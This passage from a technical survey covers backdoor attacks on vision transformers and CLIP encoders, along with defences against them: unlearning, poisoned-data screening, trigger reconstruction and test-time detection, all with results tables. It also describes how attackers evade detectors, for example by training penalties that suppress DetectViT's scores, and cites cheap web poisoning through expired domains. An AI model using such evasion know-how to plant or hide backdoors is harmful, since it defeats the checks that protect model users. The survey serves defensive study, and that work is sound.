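| IAD | 95.3% | 93.0% | 1.9% | 47.7% | 91.3% | 2.1% | 10.4% |
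| ISSBA | 95.0% | 87.8% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 92.7% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| SIG | 94.8% | 72.3% | 9.0% | 36.2% | 75.3% | 10.3% | 38.1% |
| Narcissus | 95.5% | 93.5% | 6.5% | 11.1% | 91.0% | 21.5% | 20.1% |
| Adap-Blend | 95.4% | 93.0% | 2.0% | 23.2% | 89.9% | 3.7% | 8.4% |
| Adap-Patch | 95.3% | 92.9% | 2.9% | 24.9% | 89.7% | 7.6% | 21.6% |

BI-BAU made the backdoors much weaker in every case, but two of the models lost a lot of clean accuracy. The model with the blended backdoor lost 12.5 or 22.3 points, depending on the version, and the model with SIG lost about 20. Most users would not accept a CIFAR-10 classifier with 73% accuracy.

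Overlap between the backdoor and the real task may explain the loss with SIG, which Zhu and colleagues list among the attacks with low orthogonality. This explanation is less convincing for the blended trigger. Removing that backdoor from a ResNet-18 caused a loss of only about three or four points, so something about the ViT or its training must also matter.

The results after retuning are also uneven. With an unknown target class, an ordinary BadNets patch recovered from 3.3% to 55.0%. The ViT experiment has no clean model or idealised repair for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this recovery came from a leftover backdoor and how much the model learned afresh. The experiment also doesn't compare BI-BAU with other defences, so BI-BAU's lead over them is shown only for ResNet-18 and may not hold for transformers.

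Zhu and colleagues compared BI-BAU with CleanCLIP on caption-trained CLIP models. After CleanCLIP, retuning restored a BadNets backdoor to an attack success rate (ASR) of 42.7%, and BadCLIP still had an ASR of 92.1% without any retuning. BI-BAU kept the ASR low for both attacks, before and after retuning, but reduced clean accuracy somewhat.

An attacker who controls training can make removing the backdoor reduce clean accuracy more. When Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to pull triggered and target-class features together, BI-BAU still lowered the average ASR to 6.0%, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%.

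### The methods side by side

The next table compares how the defences perform against a BadNets patch, the only trigger that all these studies include. The CleanCLIP figure after retuning comes from Zhu and colleagues, who used a different backdoored model from the one used for the rest of that row.

| Method and model | Data needed | Knowledge of the trigger | ASR before → after | CA before → after | ASR after retuning |
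|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved unlearning, ViT-S (Li) | the poisoned training set | none | 97.5% → 1.0% | 98.4% → 98.2% | not tested |
| CleanCLIP, CLIP ViT-B/32 (Abdelraheem and colleagues) | 100,000 clean pairs | none | 84.5% → 4.1% | 61.7% → 51.4% | 42.7% |
| TBAR, CLIP ViT-B/32 (Abdelraheem and colleagues) | 1,500 triggered pairs | trigger and target | 84.5% → 0.4% | 61.7% → 59.3% | not tested |
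| TBAR with DECREE, CLIP ViT-B/32 (Abdelraheem and colleagues) | a small clean set | none | 84.5% → 0.3% | 61.7% → 60.3% | not tested |
| PAM, ResNet-18 (Min and colleagues) | a small clean set | none | 100.0% → 1.1% | 94.0% → 92.1% | 3.9% |
| BI-BAU, CLIP ViT-B/32 with a head (Zhu and colleagues) | 5% of the training data, clean | target class | 97.0% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 92.6% | 0.8% |
| BI-BAU, same model (Zhu and colleagues) | 5% of the training data, clean | none | 97.0% → 3.3% | 95.2% → 85.6% | 55.0% |

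The accuracy figures aren't comparable between rows, because the CLIP models in the CleanCLIP and TBAR rows sort images into 1,000 ImageNet classes using text prompts, while the other models use ten classes. A patch is one of the easier triggers to remove, and BI-BAU's largest accuracy losses came with other attacks.

The most important missing test is whether the backdoor returns when a model repaired with TBAR is retuned. TBAR subtracts from the weights a direction obtained by training on triggered images, and retuning would push them back along roughly the same direction. Whether the backdoor returned would depend on how far the subtraction had moved the weights. The test would need only a few more epochs on a model that Abdelraheem and colleagues have already repaired.

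## Detecting poisoned images before training and at test time

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the trained model, or in each image the model receives in use. Finding the poisoned images before training is best, because the model then never learns the trigger. But someone who downloads an encoder usually has no access to its training data, so they have to inspect the model or the incoming images.

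### Sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP's training data

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* describes a way to screen captioned web data for poisoned images. The defender trains a CLIP model on all the suspect data, including the poisoned images, and computes a feature vector for every image. A typical dog photo's vector is close to those of many other dog photos. The trigger moves a poisoned image's vector away from those of clean images, and when the poisoning rate is low, few other poisoned images are near it either.

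Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_k(q)$ the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) is

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)} .$$

A score near 1 means that the space around $q$ is about as crowded as the space around its neighbours. Suppose $k = 2$ and a clean image is 0.20 from its second-nearest neighbour, while its two neighbours are 0.20 and 0.25 from theirs. The clean image scores $(1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9$. A poisoned image with the same two neighbours, but 0.60 from the second, scores $(3 + 2.4)/2 = 2.7$. A refinement called DAO raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data fill locally. With three dimensions, the poisoned image would score about 20 and the clean one about 0.76.

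The method compares each image with a random batch of 2,048 images and uses $k = 16$. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, such a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so the neighbours of a poisoned image are almost always clean.

The table gives SLOF's results on Conceptual Captions. AUC is the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. "Clean lost" is the share of clean images the defender would discard to catch 95% of the poisoned ones.

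| Trigger | ResNet-50: ASR | AUC | Clean lost | ViT-B/16: ASR | AUC | Clean lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.3% | 99.8% | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 95.0% | 97.1% | 11.2% | 19.0% | 71.5% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 83.8% | 99.9% | 0.3% | 12.2% | 96.6% | 22.1% |
| Blended | 75.9% | 99.9% | 0.03% | 95.8% | 88.4% | 62.7% |

Detection works much better with the ResNet than with the ViT. Some of the ViT's backdoors hardly worked, which could make them harder to find, but SLOF also did poorly on the blended backdoor, which had an ASR of 95.8%. For that trigger, the plain distance $d_k(q)$ worked far better, with only 0.07% of clean images lost. The paper recommends screening the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on what remains.

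The paper tested this as a defence by removing the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and training a new ResNet-50 model on the rest. The ASR fell from 100% to 0% for the patch, and to below 1% for the warp and the blended trigger. It was still 9.6% for a photo-filter trigger and 15.0% for a mixture of three triggers with different targets. Text-prompt accuracy on ImageNet dropped by at most one point.

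With the patch trigger, the defender removes about 230,000 pairs to eliminate about 230 poisoned ones. Discarding this much data does little harm because many of the outliers are junk, such as placeholders for images that are no longer available. Scoring takes 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, but training the first CLIP model takes about 100 GPU-hours.

### An accidental backdoor in Conceptual Captions

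The same scores revealed an apparently unintentional backdoor. The strongest outliers in the unpoisoned dataset included many similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They appear 798 times, in about 0.03% of the pairs, more than the 0.01% that was enough for a deliberate patch attack.

To check whether models had learned this as a trigger, the paper searched for a pattern that moves any image's features towards that caption. The resulting pattern sent 92.4% of ImageNet test images to the cake caption on the paper's own CLIP model, and 98.9% on a ResNet-50 model released by the OpenCLIP project and trained on CC12M, a larger web collection.

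Such a search can also produce an ordinary adversarial pattern on a model without a backdoor. In two control runs with "great white shark" as the target, the patterns reached only 45.4% and 13.1%. This supports the backdoor explanation, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the cake search started from a real cake picture and the shark search from random noise. More control captions, including other frequently repeated ones, would make the case stronger.

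### Higher poisoning rates

Neighbourhood scores depend on poisoned images being rare. If a batch contains many of them, they can become each other's neighbours, and their SLOF ratio returns to about 1. The paper tested this with the patch trigger.

| Poisoning rate | Average number of poisoned images per batch | AUC, SLOF | AUC, plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, $k=16$ | 0.2 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
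| 1%, $k=16$ | 20 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 5%, $k=16$ | 102 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 10%, $k=16$ | 205 | 63.0% | 95.4% |
| 10%, $k=256$ | 205 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

SLOF fails when 10% of the images are poisoned, but it works again with a neighbourhood larger than the number of poisoned images in the batch. At 1%, detection was perfect with a neighbourhood of 16, even though a batch already has enough poisoned images to fill it. The poisoned images probably don't form one tight cluster at that rate.

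For web data, the paper considers poisoning rates of 5% or more unrealistic. It cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of a web-scale dataset for about $10 by buying expired domains, but 0.1% would cost $10,000. Fine-tuning sets, by contrast, are small, and experiments often poison 10% of them.

Setting $k = 256$ may not work on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. In a batch of 2,048 images, each of the ten classes has about 200 images, roughly as many as the poisoned group. A neighbourhood of 256 would therefore extend beyond each clean image's class as well as beyond the poisoned group, and the poisoned images might look like another class. The high-rate tests all used CLIP training on varied captioned images, so they don't show whether this would happen on CIFAR-10.

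### Reconstructing a trigger from the finished model

A user who has only the model can search for a trigger instead. Karayalçin and colleagues' weight test needs no images, but it works mainly for barely visible triggers. *CLIP-Inspector* examines the model's behaviour and was designed for CoCoOp prompt tuning. The backdoor is in CoCoOp's small extra network, so a detector that examines only the frozen image encoder would miss it.

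The auditor needs the model's weights, a list of possible target classes, and about 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of those classes. For each class $c$, the method looks for one faint pattern that makes the model assign every image to $c$:

$$\delta_c = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 4/255}\;-\underset{x}{\mathrm{avg}}\Big[\,l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}\,l_k(x+\delta)\Big].$$

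Here $l_k$ is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class $k$. The constraint limits the change to 4 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. The search takes about 32 gradient steps per class, which is enough if the model already contains a shortcut to that class but usually too few otherwise. On models backdoored by one of the attacks, the pattern for the true target class succeeded on 91% of images, while patterns for other classes averaged under 5%.

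The method scores each class by how often its pattern works and how low the search's loss gets, both measured in standard deviations from the average over classes. It then standardises these scores and reports a backdoor if the highest is at least 2.

The test covered ten datasets, each with one clean and four backdoored models built on CLIP ViT-B/16. *CLIP-Inspector* classified 47 of the 50 models correctly and identified the right target class in 37 of the 40 backdoored ones. Its three errors were on tasks whose classes are hard to tell apart. It flagged a clean classifier of aircraft types as backdoored, and it missed a WaNet backdoor in a texture classifier and an optimised trigger in a satellite image classifier. That optimised trigger came from a prompt-tuning attack also named BadCLIP, unrelated to the BadCLIP described earlier.

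One false alarm in ten clean models gives only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. The threshold also looks low. If the scores of 50 classes in a clean model followed a normal distribution, the highest would exceed 2 about two thirds of the time. The scores evidently aren't normally distributed, but the paper's suggestion to calibrate the threshold on known clean and backdoored models seems wise.

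The paper also tested the method against an attacker who knows how it works and trains the model to respond only to the exact trigger, by adding training images with slightly altered triggers and correct labels. The reconstructed patterns became about 20% less effective, but the method still detected the backdoors reliably. The change also reduced the attack's success rate by 30–40%.

The reconstructed pattern can also be used to repair the model. Adding it to clean images and fine-tuning on them with their correct labels cut the average ASR from 84.4% to 6.1% without loss of clean accuracy. The paper doesn't report whether the backdoor returns after retuning. In a smaller experiment, the same method, unchanged, also found backdoors in fully fine-tuned CLIP image encoders, with three different patterns. Scanning 50 classes takes just under an hour on one A100 GPU, so 1,000 classes could take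 most of a day.

### Blocking the region with the most influence

At test time, the defender must judge each image individually. STRIP, a method from the CNN literature, blends the incoming image with 100 clean ones and flags it as suspicious if the prediction hardly varies. Subramanya and colleagues found that, in several architectures, this variation differed too little between clean and triggered ImageNet images to be useful.

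A more direct method is to locate the trigger from the attention weights, which should be possible if a patch trigger works by drawing attention to itself. Subramanya and colleagues combined the weights from all layers into a map of the regions that influenced the prediction, covered the strongest region with a 30 × 30 black square, and classified the image again. For CNNs, which have no such weights, they used Grad-CAM, a map based on the gradients of the convolutional features. They tested the defense against the hidden trigger attack, in which the trigger is never visible in the training data.

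| Encoder | ASR before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55.0% → 49.0% | 71.6% → 59.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 41.8% → 42.6% | 66.7% → 55.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% → 37.2% | 73.9% → 63.5% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% → 14.4% | 80.3% → 76.0% |
| ViT-Base | 61.4% → 16.4% | 79.0% → 76.9% |
| CaiT | 81.6% → 31.0% | 81.7% → 74.2% |

On ViT-Base, blocking cut the attack's success by almost three quarters and lowered accuracy by about two points. On the ResNets, it only lowered accuracy, because the map usually pointed away from the trigger. Part of this difference may come from the two mapping methods rather than the encoders. Blocking also worked on PatchConv, the CNN with one added attention block.

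The defender doesn't need to know the trigger's exact size. Subramanya and colleagues tried blocking squares from 10 to 70 pixels wide, and every size lowered the attack success rate (ASR), though a square as large as the trigger worked best. Training the model with the most influential tokens removed helped further, reducing the ASR on ViT-Base to 42.0% without blocking and 8.0% with it.

WaNet's trigger has no single region to cover. Blocking lowered the ASR from 41.8% to 36.0%, while a randomly placed square lowered it to 39.6%.

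An attacker can also design a trigger that barely changes the model's attention map. Liu and colleagues trained one that works in any patch, with an average attack success rate of 99.13%. By their measure, their attack was 2.79 times as robust against three defences designed for ViTs as the attacks they compared it with.

### Dropping and shuffling patches

Doan and colleagues test how an image's predicted class changes when they damage the image. They use two kinds of damage:

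- **PatchDrop** deletes a random selection of cells from a grid laid over the image. A ViT usually still recognises a clean picture afterwards, but if the deleted cells include a patch trigger, the prediction changes.
- **PatchShuffle** rearranges the cells. This destroys the objects in a clean picture, so its prediction changes, whereas pieces of an image-wide trigger still work in their new places.

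The defender repeats each operation $T$ times and counts how often the prediction changes, giving $F_d$ for dropping and $F_s$ for shuffling. The image is suspicious if $F_d$ is unusually high or $F_s$ is unusually low. The defender sets these thresholds using a small set of clean images, normally at the 90th percentile of $F_d$ and the 10th percentile of $F_s$.

Suppose the grid has 64 cells, the trigger fits into one of them, and each trial deletes six. A single trial removes the trigger 9.4% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 20 trials removes it is $1 - (58/64)^{20} \approx 86\%$. One changed prediction in 20 is a useful signal only if predictions on clean images almost never change, which depends on how robust the model is to missing cells.

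The table compares a ViT with BiT, a large pretrained ResNet. Each entry gives the share of triggered images detected, followed by the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Dataset | BadNets, ViT | BadNets, BiT | Refool, ViT | Refool, BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% / 0.5% | 90.0% / 12.3% | 90.0% / 16.8% | 79.1% / 33.1% |
| GTSRB | 94.9% / 1.2% | 93.9% / 7.1% | 84.1% / 4.4% | 83.3% / 7.9% |
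| Tiny-ImageNet | 95.8% / 35.3% | 98.6% / 57.4% | 90.9% / 12.3% | 5.1% / 1.1% |

For patch triggers, the transformer's advantage is mainly fewer false alarms. Doan and colleagues write that the false alarm rate on ViTs is below 3%, but on Tiny-ImageNet their method wrongly flags about a third of clean images.

The same method can clean a fine-tuning set, which may not be possible with neighbourhood scores at high poisoning rates. Doan and colleagues trained on poisoned data for 50 epochs, used the resulting model to flag suspicious training images, then retrained without them. With a patch trigger, the retrained ViT's ASR was 10.0% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level, and about 0.5% on the other two datasets. Clean accuracy fell by about one percent or less.

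Later attacks got around patch processing. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that its own attack kept a high attack success rate (ASR), while most of the others it tested fell below 60%. It attributes this to the fact that a defender can drop or shuffle only a limited number of patches before clean accuracy suffers. BAVT, an older attack, also kept a high ASR. *Megatron* (2024), which presents a clean-label attack on vision transformers, describes BAVT as based on the hidden trigger.

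### Comparing attention heads

Huang and colleagues' DetectViT uses the attention weights and doesn't alter the image. In a clean image, different heads usually attend to different parts of the image, whereas a patch trigger draws nearly all of them to one spot. With a blended trigger, some heads spread their attention over the whole image and others concentrate on a few patches.

Let $a^{(l,h)}$ be the weights that the CLS token gives to the $N$ patch tokens in layer $l$ and head $h$, scaled to add up to one. With $H$ heads per layer, the consistency score is the average cosine similarity between pairs of heads, taken from the layer where it is highest:

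$$S_{\text{cons}} = \max_l\;\frac{2}{H(H-1)}\sum_{h<h'}\cos\!\big(a^{(l,h)},a^{(l,h')}\big).$$

The second score uses entropy, which is low when a head concentrates on a few patches and high when it spreads its attention evenly:

$$E^{(l,h)} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i^{(l,h)}\ln a_i^{(l,h)},\qquad S_{\text{var}}=\max_l\,\mathrm{Var}_h\big(E^{(l,h)}\big).$$

Take one layer with three heads and four patches.

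| Image | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | $S_{\text{cons}}$ | $S_{\text{var}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Patch trigger | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Blended trigger | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The patch trigger changes only the first score. With the blended trigger, agreement between the heads is about as low as on the clean image, but their entropies are 1.39, 0.17 and 0.17.

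The defender computes both scores on 64 to 128 clean images from any source and sets each score's threshold at its mean plus three standard deviations. DetectViT flags an incoming image if either score exceeds its threshold. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 0.13% of clean images exceed a given threshold, so the two thresholds together should flag at most 0.27% of clean images.

BackdoorIDS, an earlier method by the same group, masks the image one patch at a time, in random order, and records the feature vector after each step. The features of a clean car image change gradually as the mask covers the car. If the image also contains a yellow square, its features stay near "bus" until the mask covers enough of the square, then jump towards "car". BackdoorIDS clusters the vectors, using a radius that depends on how close together the first five are, and flags the image if it finds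 more than one cluster.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods, along with patch processing, on nine attacks. Entries again give triggered images caught and clean images wrongly flagged.

| Attack | Model | DetectViT | BackdoorIDS | Patch processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT (optimised patch) | DeiT-T | 100% / 1.6% | 80.8% / 9.7% | 90.6% / 18.4% |
| TrojViT (several patches) | DeiT-S | 90.8% / 5.9% | 5.0% / 10.8% | 87.6% / 21.4% |
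| BadCLIP (optimised patch) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% / 0.2% | 93.2% / 16.9% | 87.0% / 26.8% |
| BadVision (faint overlay) | LLaVA-1.5 | 96.0% / 3.0% | 96.0% / 16.0% | not applicable |
| BadEncoder (patch) | ViT-T | 99.4% / 5.3% | 96.0% / 17.1% | 85.4% / 21.6% |
| DRUPE (patch, disguised features) | ViT-T | 95.6% / 4.4% | 95.1% / 22.1% | 76.0% / 23.7% |
| Low-frequency pattern | ViT-S | 93.4% / 7.1% | 0% / 26.0% | 100% / 17.1% |
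| Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack | ViT-S | 94.0% / 6.5% | 14.6% / 25.5% | 0% / 20.2% |
| Optimised blended trigger | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 99.1% / 0.6% | 45.0% / 12.8% | 88.2% / 20.9% |

DetectViT is the only one of the three detectors that works on all nine attacks. Examining attention helps it detect attacks such as TrojViT, which alters the classification head and leaves the encoder clean, so BackdoorIDS can find almost nothing in the features. The trigger patches still attract attention. DetectViT needs both of its scores, because it caught none of the BadVision images without the entropy score.

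None of the nine attacks uses a warping trigger, so it is unknown whether DetectViT would detect WaNet. DetectViT also needs a CLS token, so it can't be used with Swin, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect a trigger that is a natural feature of the image. It takes only 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per image because the model computes the attention weights anyway, whereas BackdoorIDS took 0.2 to 3.3 seconds.

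BackdoorIDS needs no calibration images and works on CNNs. In the group's original tests, it caught 93.1% of BadCLIP images on a CLIP ResNet-50, but its false alarm rates there ranged from 17% to 28%, higher than in the later comparison. When flagged images were counted as errors, accuracy on a CLIP ViT-B/32 fell from 61.4% to 46.9%. Heavy JPEG compression also made the detector fail completely on that model.

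### Attackers who know about DetectViT

An attacker who controls training can add a penalty that keeps the detection scores low. Huang and colleagues tried this with four attacks.

| Attack | Penalty on | Triggered images caught | ASR | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | none | 100% | 100% | 83.0% |
| BadViT | both scores | 100% | 100% | 40.7% |
| BadCLIP | none | 100% | 99.99% | 61.4% |
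| BadCLIP | consistency | 100% | 99.96% | 61.1% |
| BadCLIP | both scores | 0.3% | 14.9% | 61.4% |
| BadVision | none | 96% | 99% | 85.4 |
| BadVision | entropy variance | 0% | 35% | 85.2 |
| BadVision | both scores | 0% | 11% | 83.0 |

For BadVision, clean performance is measured as a caption quality score. With BadViT and BadCLIP, lowering the consistency score raised the entropy score, so DetectViT still detected every triggered image. The results for TrojViT, the fourth attack, stayed the same because its training doesn't modify the encoder that produces the scores.

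Huang and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can't suppress both signals without destroying the attack is stronger than the BadVision results support. An attack success rate of 35%, with no detections and almost no loss of caption quality, is still useful to someone who can submit several images. If the attempts are independent, three give a 73% chance of at least one success. Huang and colleagues also didn't test Liu and colleagues' trigger, which is already trained to keep the attention map close to normal.

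### False alarms when triggers are rare

In the tests of DetectViT, 5% of the images carried a trigger. In real use the share would probably be far smaller, and then even a low false alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. Let $\pi$ be the share of incoming images with a trigger, $t$ the share of these that the detector catches, and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of flagged images that really carry a trigger is

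$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f} .$$

Suppose one image in 10,000 carries a trigger, so a million images include 100 triggered ones. With DetectViT's best result, a detection rate of $t = 100\%$ and a false positive rate of $f = 0.17\%$, the detector flags all 100 and about 1,700 clean images. Only 5.6% of the flagged images carry a trigger. If 5% of all images carried a trigger, as in the tests, about 97% of the flagged images would.

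The 0.17% figure is also the most favourable available. It comes from BadCLIP with thresholds set on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photos. With 128 calibration images from six other sources, the false positive rate on the same model ranged from 2.7% to 8.5%, because their scores are spread differently from those of the images under test. The table applies the one-in-10,000 share to several results for BadCLIP on CLIP ViT-B/32. The BackdoorIDS row uses the rates from its original tests.

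| Detector | Triggered images caught, per million | Clean images flagged, per million | Flagged images that carry a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectViT, thresholds from iNaturalist | 100 | 1,700 | 5.6% |
| DetectViT, thresholds from PASCAL VOC | 100 | 26,500 | 0.4% |
| DetectViT, thresholds from Food101 | 100 | 85,200 | 0.1% |
| BackdoorIDS | 96 | 257,600 | 0.04% |
| Patch processing | 87 | 267,800 | 0.03% |

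The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to flagged images. A photo service could refuse 0.17% of uploads without much trouble, but a person reviewing every alarm would see 17 clean images for each one containing a trigger. False alarms matter less when filtering training data, because losing a few thousand clean images out of millions hardly affects the model.

Running a slower detector on only the flagged images could reduce the review work. If BackdoorIDS checked DetectViT's 1,800 alarms and the two detectors' errors were independent, the rates from the nine-attack comparison imply that about 93 triggered images and 290 clean ones would remain flagged, so roughly one alarm in four would be real. However, the errors may well be correlated, because both detectors could flag a clean picture with one very conspicuous object.
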